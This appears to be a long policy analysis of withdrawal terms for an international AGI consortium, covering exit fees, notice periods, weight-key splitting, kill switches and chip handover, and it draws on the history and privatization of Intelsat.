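Here W is what the member expects to make on its own, R is the refund for its equity, and F is any exit fee. On the other side, s is the member's share of the project, and P − C is the project's expected future income minus its future costs. Before a breakthrough, W is small for almost every member. After one, W could jump within weeks, while a refund based on past spending would hardly change.

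Suppose P − C is $1 trillion and the consortium values its assets at $200 billion. For a member with a 5% share, staying is worth $50 billion and the refund for leaving is $10 billion, so it gains by leaving if it expects to make more than $40 billion alone. Forfeiting the refund would raise that threshold to $50 billion, and adding a $10 billion fee would raise it to $60 billion. This might keep a country with few chips from leaving. The United States, with a 52% share, would be much harder to keep. If it expected to make $800 billion alone and still received its refund, the fee would have to exceed $384 billion to make staying worth more than leaving, and a government thinking about military advantage might leave anyway.

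An exit fee also has to be collected from a government that has already left. If the United States has not paid $260 million to a health agency, an AGI consortium should not count on collecting a sum a thousand times larger. Forfeited equity is more dependable because the consortium already holds the money. But forfeiture also makes it hard for smaller members to leave. If the dominant member breaks the rules, they should be able to leave with their money, so the treaty would need an exception for them and someone impartial to apply it.

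A minimum term, during which no member may leave, is simpler. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member may leave at any time, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which barred withdrawal for its first three years. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the government had to wait out those three years and then give a year's notice. A fixed term would be less useful for keeping members from leaving after a breakthrough, which could easily come just after the term ended.

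During the drafting of the Paris Agreement, AILAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries, proposed that a country's withdrawal take effect only once the country had met its current emissions commitment. This rule would have adapted better than the one-year notice period in the final agreement. An AGI consortium could similarly require a departing member to help fund the current training run to its end and to stay bound by the treaty until the results had been assessed.

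The most promising remedy is probably a restriction that outlasts membership. Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. An AGI treaty could similarly bind a former member to the training limit for two or three years. This would reduce W directly, because the member could not immediately use what it had learned. The treaty would have to spell this out, since article 70 of the Vienna Convention otherwise releases a departing state from having to keep performing the treaty. The other members would also need a way to check compliance in a country that had left, which would be easier if they had already removed the project's chips.

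### How much notice?

Finke's appendix describes the exit terms of several arms-control and climate treaties, but it lists the notice period for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, when the treaty requires three. The table compares some of these terms with Intelsat's rule, Finke's proposal, the Vienna Convention's default rule, and the agreement of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organization that Magliveras has analysed.

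| Agreement | Notice a departing state must give |
|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1973 | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Finke's proposed limit on AI training | 4 months |
| WAICO | At least 1 year |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first three years |
| Treaty with no exit clause, if withdrawal is allowed at all | At least 12 months |
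| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years, after about 14 years |

Finke bases his four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting on the building. The fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months, but the quickest completion of a frontier facility so far took about four. If members had to give longer notice than that, the outsider could catch up before they were free to respond. He adds that four months falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*. Roughly seven in ten of them therefore require at least as much notice, and Intelsat's three months was short by the same standard.

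The reasoning is sound for a treaty that only limits training, but not for a joint project. If an outsider began to catch up, the consortium could respond with a larger training run of its own, and nobody would have to leave. The remaining members would mainly need time to replace a departing partner's money and computing power. Since a data centre may take a year to build, a year's notice seems closer to the right length than four months.

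If a departing member lost its votes on the first day of a year's notice, it would spend that year obeying decisions in which it had no say. Intelsat hardly had this problem because its notice period was shorter. The member might reasonably keep a vote on safety rules that still bound it, while losing its votes on new spending and its access to new research.

### How often states leave, and what threats achieve

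Withdrawals from international organizations are uncommon. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations. They found no recent increase. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when their power was declining and they expected to have less leverage later. Nationalism and populism were not consistent causes. About half of the states that left eventually returned.

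Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. Some threats still win concessions. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. When President Trump threatened to leave NATO the same year, other members sped up their planned increases in defence spending. Both threats came from an unusually powerful country, and two successes do not establish how often threats work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the conditions for success as nuanced and note that leaving damages a country's reputation as a reliable partner.

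Their findings suggest that an AGI consortium should expect members to bargain over leaving more often than they leave. A long notice period would give that bargaining more time to work, since the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. The treaty should also set terms for rejoining. Without them, a member could leave while costs were high and buy back in at the old price once the project became profitable.

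The pattern of decline may not hold for AGI. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, rising powers have reason to wait because they can negotiate better terms later. That makes sense for a country that still needs the organization, but a member that had just learned how to build AGI might no longer need its partners, and so would have no reason to wait. Most of the organizations in their data probably owned little that a departing member could copy and use to compete, so past rates of withdrawal are a poor guide to withdrawals after a breakthrough.

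The departure of one important member can also encourage others to leave. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years, although they may simply have shared its complaints. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organizations usually survive withdrawals, but that losing founding members raises the risk of collapse. In MacAskill's plan, founders hold two thirds of the equity and all the computing power is on their territory.

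### Does an exit clause make the promise weaker?

Exit clauses are very common in treaties, as Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) observes, and they arguably help. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) treats them as insurance. A government is more willing to join if it can leave when circumstances change or other members drop out. A long notice period also protects it if its partners suddenly act opportunistically. Even the draft treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligence described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) includes a process for orderly withdrawal, although the institute had more reason than most to lock members in because it considers superintelligence a threat to every state on Earth.

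Finke is less convinced that a withdrawal clause is needed. He includes one mainly because an outside country might catch up, and would leave it out if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which no member could leave for about fourteen years, and disputed withdrawals from nuclear treaties.

The WHO's history also suggests that states will join an organization without an exit clause. Nearly every country joined even though the WHO's constitution has no withdrawal provision, and only the United States obtained a special right to leave. But WHO membership imposes few burdens and leaves a country free to run its own health system. Members of an AGI consortium would give up the right to train their own large models, and would want to know for how long. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exit clause for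 itself, and its partners should demand one too.

An exit clause can work for nearly every member and still fail in the case that matters most. About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and any of them may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has tried. It gave notice in 1993, took it back before the period ended, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many other members do not recognize the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. One departure in more than half a century is a very good record for a treaty of that size, but an AGI consortium might not survive even one if the member that left could build AGI on its own.

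## What happens to the models, chips and know-how when a member leaves?

Whether a former member could build AGI on its own depends on what it takes with it. A country that left Intelsat took a refund and kept its own ground equipment, while Intelsat kept control of the satellites. A country that leaves an AGI consortium might also have a copy of the model weights, some researchers who know how the project trained them, and a data centre full of the project's chips, and a refund would not settle what happens to any of these.

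Model weights are the easiest of the three to take. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the other members might never learn that a copy existed. Researchers can't hand back what they know. A departing member can fully return only the chips, but they may be on its own territory, where its police control access to them.

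### What Intelsat members shared and kept

Article 17 of the Operating Agreement attached to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* gave Intelsat the right to see all inventions and technical information resulting from any serious research or development it paid for, and to pass them on to its Signatories. The Signatories could use this material free of charge with Intelsat's satellites and the earth stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, Signatories had to agree fair terms with the owner, usually the contractor that had done the work.

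Under Article 21, a departing Signatory kept any rights it had acquired that would otherwise have continued, unless Intelsat had compensated it for them. Neither article required the Signatory to return documents or stop using what its engineers had learned. The settlement also excluded the value of this knowledge, because Intelsat calculated its own value as the original cost of its assets minus depreciation and debts.

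Intelsat gave up little by being this generous, because knowing how to build an earth station is not much use without satellites, and few countries could launch any. Intelsat also had fewer sensitive technologies to lose than one might expect. Forethought's 2025 report notes that American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems.

Under MacAskill's AGI draft, by contrast, the consortium, rather than its contractors, would own all the intellectual property, including the models. A former member would therefore have no right to the weights unless the treaty gave it one. The former member would also lose the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. If it trained no large models of its own, it could still qualify as a non-member in good standing and pay to use some of the models over the internet,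 though the consortium could switch off that access at any time.

These are sensible defaults, but the physical safeguards matter more, because a government that left the treaty with a working copy of the weights could ignore the consortium's ownership.

### Data centres and kill switches

The draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's 2026 note includes only one of MacAskill's three physical safeguards: placing half the computing power outside the United States. The other two, kill switches and split weights, appear only in the note's main text, so a government that signed the draft as it stands would get neither.

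The note does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one could, New Zealand could shut down the entire project as it left, or demand concessions for not doing so. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent this, but it would also slow their response if a host seized a data centre. Either way, a departing member should lose its access to switches abroad on the day it gives notice. The others should keep their access to the switches for data centres on its soil until the chips have been removed.

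A host can easily defeat a switch that depends on a shutdown signal by cutting the cable. Chips that stop working unless they keep receiving new licences would be safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI chips, describes such a design, in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip halt parts of it when the licence runs out. Several governments could share the power to issue licences.

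The technology is some way off. The review found no prototype of a system in which several governments jointly authorize training runs. It lists as an open question what should happen when a government whose approval is needed does not respond, as a departing member might well do. It also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this general type, and another four years to deploy them widely. A consortium that bought its own chips might shorten the second period, since it would only have to equip its own data centres. Protecting against a state with physical access to the chips would still be the hardest part.

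The United States might also refuse. The Forethought note acknowledges this in a footnote and offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. This would need little new technology for chips located in their owner's territory. But the United States would keep its half even if the others destroyed theirs, so the threat would deter it only if half the chips were too few for what it wanted to do.

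Hosting a data centre does not guarantee control of it. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for running AI across many organizations, points out that hosting a model locally gives a country less independence if the system needs logins, keys or downloads from abroad. The allies' half of the computing power would be much less useful to them if an American contractor held the administrator accounts. The consortium could use the same dependence against a departing host by withholding the keys its data centre needs to run. Unless the lock was built into the chips, though, the host could wipe the machines and install its own software.

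### Splitting a key among nine founders

The split weights rely on better-established mathematics. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, which is a very large number, and divide the key into shares. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, and anyone with fewer shares learns nothing about it.

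For example, suppose the threshold is two and the key is 7. A straight line crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a slope chosen at random (say 3). Each founder gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two founders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One founder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

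MacAskill wants two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, which means six of the nine. A threshold of six needs a curve instead of a line:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The numbers a₁ to a₅ are random. The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(9). Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. (This is exactly true in real systems because they work with remainders after division by a large prime.) Any of 84 groups of six founders could open the weights.

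If one founder left with its share, any six of the other eight could still open the weights. If three left, each of the remaining six would have a veto. If four left, neither the remaining five nor the departed four could open the weights without help from the other group. The five would need only one former member's share, but that member could charge a great deal for it.

The remaining founders can avoid this by acting early. Six of them can decrypt the weights, encrypt them with a new key and issue new shares, with whatever threshold suits the smaller group. If six members remained, they might set the threshold at four, which would keep the two-thirds rule. They would have to do this before the fourth departure, unless a former member was willing to help. The treaty should therefore require it whenever a founder gives notice.

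Even after the project issues new shares, any six of the original nine can still open any surviving copy of the weights encrypted with the old key. A founder that left with such a copy would need five more old shares, which it could not get if the other eight founders had all deleted theirs. But nobody can prove that they have deleted a share, and a spy might find five forgotten backups. Reissuing shares therefore protects models trained after a departure much better than encrypted models the former member already had.

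Every founder should also hold a complete encrypted copy. If the only copy is in an American data centre, the other founders could hold all the shares they need but have no copy to decrypt. A founder that leaves could take its copy with it, but couldn't use it without the shares.

This scheme would give the founders equal shares of the key, which doesn't fit the draft's voting rules. Releasing a model's weights requires a vote that the United States can block, yet any six of the other founders could unlock them without its consent. The United States would probably notice this gap. The project could give it a technical veto by splitting the key into two pieces and requiring both. The United States would hold one piece, and the other eight founders would divide the second so that any five of them could reconstruct it. If the United States then left, the remaining members would lose access to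 every model they had stored. They should resist this arrangement even if they accept an American veto over ordinary decisions.

### When the model is running

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. A computer normally has to decrypt a model before running it, and during training the weights change constantly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends confidential computing as a partial remedy. This runs the model inside a sealed-off part of the chip that even the machine's administrators cannot read. The paper also recommends developing tamper-resistant hardware modules to hold weights.

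Confidential computing is already on sale and would make theft by an employee harder, but it may not stop theft by the state that owns the building. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the technology was not yet ready for whole training clusters, and attackers can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and timing. A host government could take as long as it liked to make these measurements.

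If the United States seized the data centres just after the project created AGI, as MacAskill fears, the model would probably be running or have just finished training in one of them, with its weights decrypted across thousands of chips. American officials might be able to copy it without asking any other founder for its share of the key. So the split key, which would work well against a member that left with a stored copy, would do little to stop the member that hosted the newest model.

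*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes two ways to run a model without letting any one party see all of it. The parties can compute directly on encrypted weights, or they can divide the model so that each holds different parts. Computing on encrypted weights is probably far too slow for a frontier model. If the model is divided, a departing member would leave with some of the parts and might try to recreate the rest. Researchers have studied how much computing that would take.

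*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a more encouraging trial. The UK AI Safety Institute tested one of Anthropic's models on biology questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment. The institute did this without seeing the model's weights or showing Anthropic the questions, and either party could refuse any computation. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. The trial is good evidence that a government and a company can share control of a running model when both want the arrangement to work, though a host that wanted to break in would be a much harder test.

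Another option is to keep decrypted weights in very few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests limiting them to the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few others, though it says that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. An AGI consortium could spread encrypted backups across all nine founders and run its newest model at only two or three sites, but the governments hosting those sites would then be best placed to leave with the model.

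### Giving up the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would let a state leave only after it had given up the means to build dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the draft, proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs, with no joint project. Article XV allows withdrawal on the same grounds as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three.

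During that year, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place approved by the treaty's Executive Council, or disable them permanently. A cluster is large if it has more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues write that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

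This approach is attractive for an AGI consortium because a former member might have the weights and the methods but could make little use of either without chips. But the terms are too harsh to copy unchanged. A limit of 16 chips would take ordinary AI computing away from universities, hospitals and businesses. The rule on chipmaking equipment would affect the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea most, and the Dutch government is unlikely to sign a treaty under which leaving could mean dismantling much of ASML's business. It would probably be enough for a departing member to return the project's chips and accept inspections of its largest remaining data centres.

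The other members could enforce even the harsh version against a small country, since they could stop selling it chips. Enforcing it against a major power would be harder. The Executive Council in the Scher draft would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could order a short-notice inspection only by consensus, so either country could presumably block an inspection of its own sites during its notice year.

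Article XII of the draft allows any member to act against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, including one that has left the treaty. Members should normally try sanctions first, but they may also launch cyberattacks, seize chips and carry out military strikes. The Council would review such actions but need not approve them in advance. If the United States left and kept its chips, enforcement would depend on whether China was prepared to sabotage or bomb American data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but they think an explicit threat would improve deterrence.

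That threat might be somewhat credible between nuclear-armed rivals, but it would have almost no credibility among the founders of MacAskill's consortium, because nobody expects Canada or the Netherlands to attack a data centre in Virginia.

Scher and colleagues also mention placing important data centres in third countries, where the other members could confiscate or destroy them if one member withdrew. For the AGI consortium, this would mean moving most of the chips out of the United States, which would remove one of the country's main reasons to join. The new host country could also seize the chips.

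### If the host keeps everything

Suppose the United States left, kept its half of the chips and copied the newest model. The remaining founders would still have the other half of the computing power and eight of the nine key shares, two more than they needed. If they also held up-to-date encrypted copies of the weights, they could decrypt them and carry on.

They could not take AGI away from the United States, but they could ensure that it was not the only country with it. This seems a more realistic aim for the safeguards than preventing a seizure altogether, and it would reduce the gain from a seizure. The treaty could require the contractor to save the model at short intervals during training and send every founder an encrypted copy each time. The copies would not serve this purpose if decrypting them required American consent. A disadvantage is that this would put more encrypted copies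 of a possibly dangerous model in more countries.

The treaty could also make the data centres legally immune from the host's authorities. Intelsat's treaty provided for a headquarters agreement and a protocol on privileges and immunities, but MacAskill's draft has no equivalent. Immunity would make a seizure plainly unlawful, so the other members would not have to argue about whether they were entitled to stop shipping chips. It would not prevent the host from seizing the data centres by force.

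### Staff, secrets and tiers of access

Keys and switches can't control what people remember. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that many people get access to a large model's weights because building it takes many teams. Many more will know the methods, including which expensive ideas failed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, with a critical group probably in the hundreds. A member that brought home even a few dozen of the right people could save years of work.

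Confidentiality contracts would help less than usual, because a former member's own courts would have to enforce them against people its government wanted to employ. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers who have worked in restricted areas and keeping track of their jobs. They also cite a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. An AGI consortium could offer good pay and residence permits to staff whose country was leaving. Many would probably stay, since the best computers and colleagues would still be at the project, but the consortium could not keep those who wanted to go home.

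A more basic objection is that a project with so many governments can't keep its technology secret even if nobody leaves. Forethought's 2026 note acknowledges that having more participants could make security harder. But private companies would struggle with security too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that preventing determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A joint project would have that help, though it would also involve more people.

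Forethought's 2025 report answers the objection by limiting who joins and what they see. The narrowest version of its proposal admits only the Five Eyes allies. A broader version gives a few founders full access to the technology and later members less. If those later members could use the models only over the internet, the consortium could cut them off when they left, and they would have learned little about how to build their own. Intelsat's rules would not have allowed this, because Article 17 required it to share inventions with all Signatories on equal terms. Later members of an AGI consortium might reasonably want to pay less for less access.

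Tiers give little protection against the most dangerous departure, that of a founder. The project could divide its secrets among the founders too, so that no country's researchers learned the whole method. But under the draft, the founders are also supposed to make sure that the AI is not loyal to any single country or person. To check that, a government needs experts who understand the training in detail, and it would take those experts home if it left.

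## Why was Intelsat privatized, and how was it done?

Intelsat's membership kept growing, from 79 states in 1971 to about 144 in 2000, and no member's departure brought the consortium to an end. In July 2001 the members moved its satellites into a company that they owned, and in January 2005 the company's shareholders sold it to private investors for about $5 billion. Competition had weakened the case for a consortium, and many members had their own business reasons for wanting a change. They were also under pressure from the United States, because under the ORBIT Act of 2000 Intelsat could lose access to much of the US market unless they privatized it on terms set by Congress.

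### Competition from satellites and cables

In 1962 many American politicians thought of satellite communications as a natural monopoly, a service that one system can provide more cheaply than two. Regional systems were the first to test this idea. According to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown* (2005), a legal history of the privatization, Intelsat accepted Eutelsat's separate system for western Europe in 1979, and soon afterwards accepted Palapa in southeast Asia and Arabsat in the Middle East.

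American competitors on the Atlantic routes were a bigger threat. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. Two months later Intelsat passed a resolution urging its members not to help set up one between the United States and Europe. All 109 members except the United States supported it. But Intelsat did not use its formal procedure for objecting to a system that would do it economic harm, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, soon authorized the first one. PanAmSat, a Connecticut company, launched its first satellite in 1988. By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and Intelsat owned only 17 of them.

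Undersea cables probably took more of Intelsat's telephone business than rival satellites did. AT&T completed the first fibre-optic cable across an ocean in 1988, and another crossed the Pacific in 1991. By 1996 such cables carried three times as many ordinary international calls to and from the United States (excluding Canada and Mexico) as satellites did, and six times as much private-line traffic. Cable companies laid so much fibre in the following years that four Atlantic cables from the early 1990s soon accounted for only 0.01% of transatlantic capacity.

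This competition was especially hard on Intelsat because its treaty required uniform, non-discriminatory prices. Suppose a circuit costs $60 to provide on a busy route and $140 on a remote one, and Intelsat charges $100 for both. A rival can offer the busy route at $80 and ignore the remote one. If Intelsat matches the rival's price everywhere, it loses $60 on every remote circuit. If it keeps charging $100, its customers on the busy route leave, and their payments no longer cover its losses on the remote one. Intelsat's right to object to separate systems was partly meant to prevent this, but Intelsat could not enforce that right.

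The other cause Forethought's 2025 report gives is the end of the Cold War, which may have made governments more willing to treat satellites as an ordinary business. But it can't have started the process, because Reagan opened the market to Intelsat's rivals five years before the Berlin Wall fell.

### Privileges and handicaps

Intelsat's competitors complained about its legal privileges. It paid no national income taxes, courts could not hear suits against it or enforce judgments on its property, and nobody could compel it to hand over documents. Alpha Lyracom, a would-be competitor, sued Intelsat and COMSAT, accusing them of boycotting rival systems and delaying the consultations those systems needed. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1991 because both defendants were immune.

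The rivals also had trouble getting into national markets. Many of Intelsat's Signatories were themselves the regulators who decided which satellite systems could serve their countries, according to *Competition in International Satellite Communications* by the GAO (the US Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office). A company like PanAmSat might therefore have to ask permission from a telephone authority that owned part of its main competitor.

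Intelsat's managers thought its status did it more harm than good. Conny Kullman, its Director General, told the US Senate in 1998 that it was "a somewhat handicapped player". It had to serve places that no competitor wanted, negotiate decisions among 143 members, and sell only satellite capacity, while its rivals could sell complete services to end customers. These complaints were self-interested too, but Intelsat's falling market share suggests that its privileges were worth less than its rivals claimed.

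After the members decided in principle in 1999 to privatize Intelsat, the Board of Governors listed seven reasons why the existing structure could not last. Intelsat could not adjust its prices quickly, governments decided who could sell its services, and its procedures were slow and let competitors see what it was planning. Its owners had unlimited liability for its debts, which made them cautious. It could not easily raise money from outside investors or profit from its inventions. And because investment shares followed use, a Signatory had to put in more capital as its traffic grew, whether or not it thought satellites were a good investment.

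In 2000, Intelsat's 63 private Signatories, including COMSAT, held about 70% of its equity. The other 80 Signatories were government agencies and held about 30%. A telephone company facing competition at home would naturally have preferred shares it could sell over a stake that obliged it to keep investing.

### The ORBIT Act

In 1997, Thomas Bliley, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to force Intelsat's privatization. The House passed it the following year by 403 to 16, but the Senate did not take it up. A revised version became the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act*, or ORBIT Act, which President Clinton signed on 17 March 2000. The State Department had argued that such a law was unnecessary because negotiations were going well and existing regulators could protect American interests. John Dingell, a Democratic congressman, warned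 that the United States could not impose its will on 143 other countries "by legislative fiat".

Congress could not amend the Intelsat treaty alone, so the Act set conditions for privatization and required the FCC to apply them when deciding what it would license Intelsat or its successor to sell in the United States. Intelsat had to privatize by 1 April 2001. The new company had to be subject to the laws of a country with effective competition rules and an open satellite market, and it could not inherit Intelsat's immunities or preferential access to orbital positions.

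The Act also tried to separate the company from its former owners. About six months after privatization, the company had to sell shares to the public and list them on a major stock exchange to "substantially dilute" the Signatories' combined ownership. Congress set no numerical threshold and left the FCC to judge whether the dilution was substantial. Most of the directors had to be people who did not work for or represent a Signatory. No manager of a Signatory could also manage the company, and the residual organization could not own any of the company.

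If the FCC found that the privatization would harm competition in the United States, it had to limit or revoke Intelsat's right to provide any services there other than ordinary telephone connections and occasional television transmissions. Services that American security and law-enforcement agencies needed were exempt. Until Intelsat met the conditions, it could not offer new services such as television broadcasts direct to homes, and the US government had to oppose its applications for orbital positions to provide them. About 22% of Intelsat's traffic went to or from the United States in 1999, so these restrictions were a serious threat. Congress also offered a reward for privatizing, which was the end of an old ban on Intelsat's selling US domestic services.

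One section directly targeted other governments. It required the Commerce Department to list any Intelsat members outside the World Trade Organization (WTO) that were "not supporting pro-competitive privatization". The FCC could then forbid American telephone companies to pay carriers in those countries more than cost for completing calls. A poor country whose telephone company earned foreign currency from incoming calls could therefore have lost revenue by opposing the American plan in Intelsat.

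The legality of the United States' main threat was never tested. In August 2000 the European Commission said that the Act might violate American WTO commitments, and that the European Union would consider a formal dispute if the United States used the Act against European interests. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), no dispute arose, because Intelsat privatized in line with the Act and the FCC never had to shut it out.

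### From treaty organization to company

Intelsat's members took the first step toward privatization in March 1998, when their Assembly decided to create New Skies, a separate company based in the Netherlands, and give it some of Intelsat's satellites. The FCC at first authorized New Skies to serve the United States for only three years, while the company made itself independent of Intelsat. New Skies soon behaved like any other competitor, asking the FCC in March 2000 to ensure that Intelsat gained no undue advantage from having been an intergovernmental organization.

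In October 1999, meeting in Penang, the Assembly decided in principle to privatize the rest of Intelsat, subject to several conditions that the FCC (2000) described to Congress. Intelsat first had to assess whether the new company would be allowed to operate in enough countries without a treaty to rely on. The members also wanted to choose which country would license the satellites. Because the United States had registered Intelsat's orbital positions with the International Telecommunication Union on their behalf, the members required the FCC to agree to transfer the registrations if they chose another country. Five months later, the ORBIT Act required the president and the FCC to ensure that the United States kept the registrations.

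A new American company, Intelsat LLC, had already applied for US licences in January 2000. The FCC granted them in August, for 17 existing satellites and 10 planned ones, on the condition that the privatization met the Act's requirements. PanAmSat and another American competitor, GE Americom, argued that the decision was premature but did not object in principle. Only Japan Satellite Systems asked for Intelsat to be dissolved and its assets redistributed, as the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion Order and Authorization* (2000) records. This would have prevented a single company from inheriting the whole fleet, but the FCC was not willing to force a break-up.

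The Board of Governors recommended the United States as the licensing country in September, with the United Kingdom in reserve in case the American terms got worse. The Assembly met in Washington from 13 to 17 November 2000 and approved the plan unanimously, according to Intelsat's announcement, *Historic Assembly Says All Systems Go for 2001* (SpaceRef). The Assembly amended the treaty to remove the Signatories and the Board of Governors. The residual organization would supervise the company's public duties, including service to poor countries that depended on Intelsat. The members would not have agreed to privatize without this protection, and the United States supported it.

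The amendments needed ratification by two thirds of the member states, or 96, and these states also had to hold two thirds of the investment shares. The 96th state ratified on 1 September 2004 and the amendments took effect that November, but the members had transferred the satellites more than three years earlier. They had planned for this gap. A government that changed its mind in 2002 could still refuse to ratify, but it could no longer keep the satellites in public ownership. If an AGI consortium copied this timetable, a private company could have the model weights for years before the members' parliaments finished approving the sale.

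On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets and debts to the new group of companies, which had assets of about $3 billion. The parent, Intelsat Ltd, was in Bermuda for tax reasons. Intelsat LLC, in Delaware, held the American licences, and the headquarters and most of the operations stayed in Washington. The United Kingdom would license future satellites in certain higher frequency bands.

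Each Signatory received shares in Intelsat Ltd in proportion to its investment share in March 2001. Some companies that had invested in Intelsat without being Signatories received shares on the same basis. COMSAT had the largest holding, with 21.8%, followed by India's VSNL with 5.4% and France Telecom with 4.2%. On the first day the former Signatories together owned 86.1% of the company. They no longer had to adjust their investment to match their use of the satellites, and they could now sell their holdings.

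### How Congress relaxed the terms

The FCC had decided in May 2001 that the privatization would satisfy the Act except for the public share sale, which was still to come. The sale never took place. The GAO report and the FCC (2013) give the successive changes to its deadline.

| Date of change | Made by | New deadline for the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Congress (original Act) | About 1 October 2001; the FCC may extend to 31 December 2002 |
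| 2001 | FCC | 31 December 2002 |
| October 2002 | Congress | 31 December 2003; the FCC may extend to 30 June 2004 |
| December 2003 | FCC | 30 June 2004 |
| May 2004 | Congress | 30 June 2005; the FCC may extend to 31 December 2005 |
| October 2004 | Congress | A private sale may replace the public one |

The FCC granted the extensions because market conditions were poor. In May 2004, the former Signatories still owned 76.6% of the company. The GAO notes that some thought this figure should exclude COMSAT's shares, because Lockheed Martin had bought COMSAT and had never been a Signatory. Excluding them would lower the figure to 54.8%. By either measure, the company had made little progress in three years toward the separation that Congress wanted.

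The Act did restrict what the company could sell. In March 2004 Intelsat Ltd bought four satellites over North America from Loral, a bankrupt competitor, for about $961 million. Some of Loral's customers used them to broadcast television directly to homes, a service the Act barred Intelsat from providing until it had diluted the Signatories' ownership. The FCC ordered Intelsat to stop providing it within 180 days and later extended the deadline by another 180 days.

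The deadline may also have delayed the sale of the company. Some investors had made preliminary offers to buy some or all of Intelsat Ltd, but in April 2004 the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had suspended talks with them. Satellite Today's *Intelsat Draws Investor Interest* (2004) quotes the filing, which gives the June deadline for the public share sale as one reason. Congress extended the deadline in May, Intelsat withdrew its plan for the public share sale, and in August it announced a sale to four private investors.

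This sale would remove the former Signatories entirely, which was more than the Act required, but it would not leave Intelsat with publicly traded shares. Shareholders approved it by a 99% majority on 10 October 2004. Two weeks later, Congress changed the law to permit a private sale that substantially diluted the Signatories' holdings. The investors completed the purchase through a company called Zeus Holdings on 28 January 2005, paying $3 billion in cash and taking on $2 billion of debt. In April the FCC ruled that Intelsat had met the Act's final ownership condition.

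Congress had also banned mergers and management ties between Intelsat and New Skies for eleven years after privatization, to stop the members from splitting the business and then recombining it. It repealed the ban in July 2005, as Satellite Today (2005) reported, leaving only ordinary competition law to govern such ties. A rule barring former Signatories from regaining control of Intelsat stayed in force after the sale.

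### Did the members choose it?

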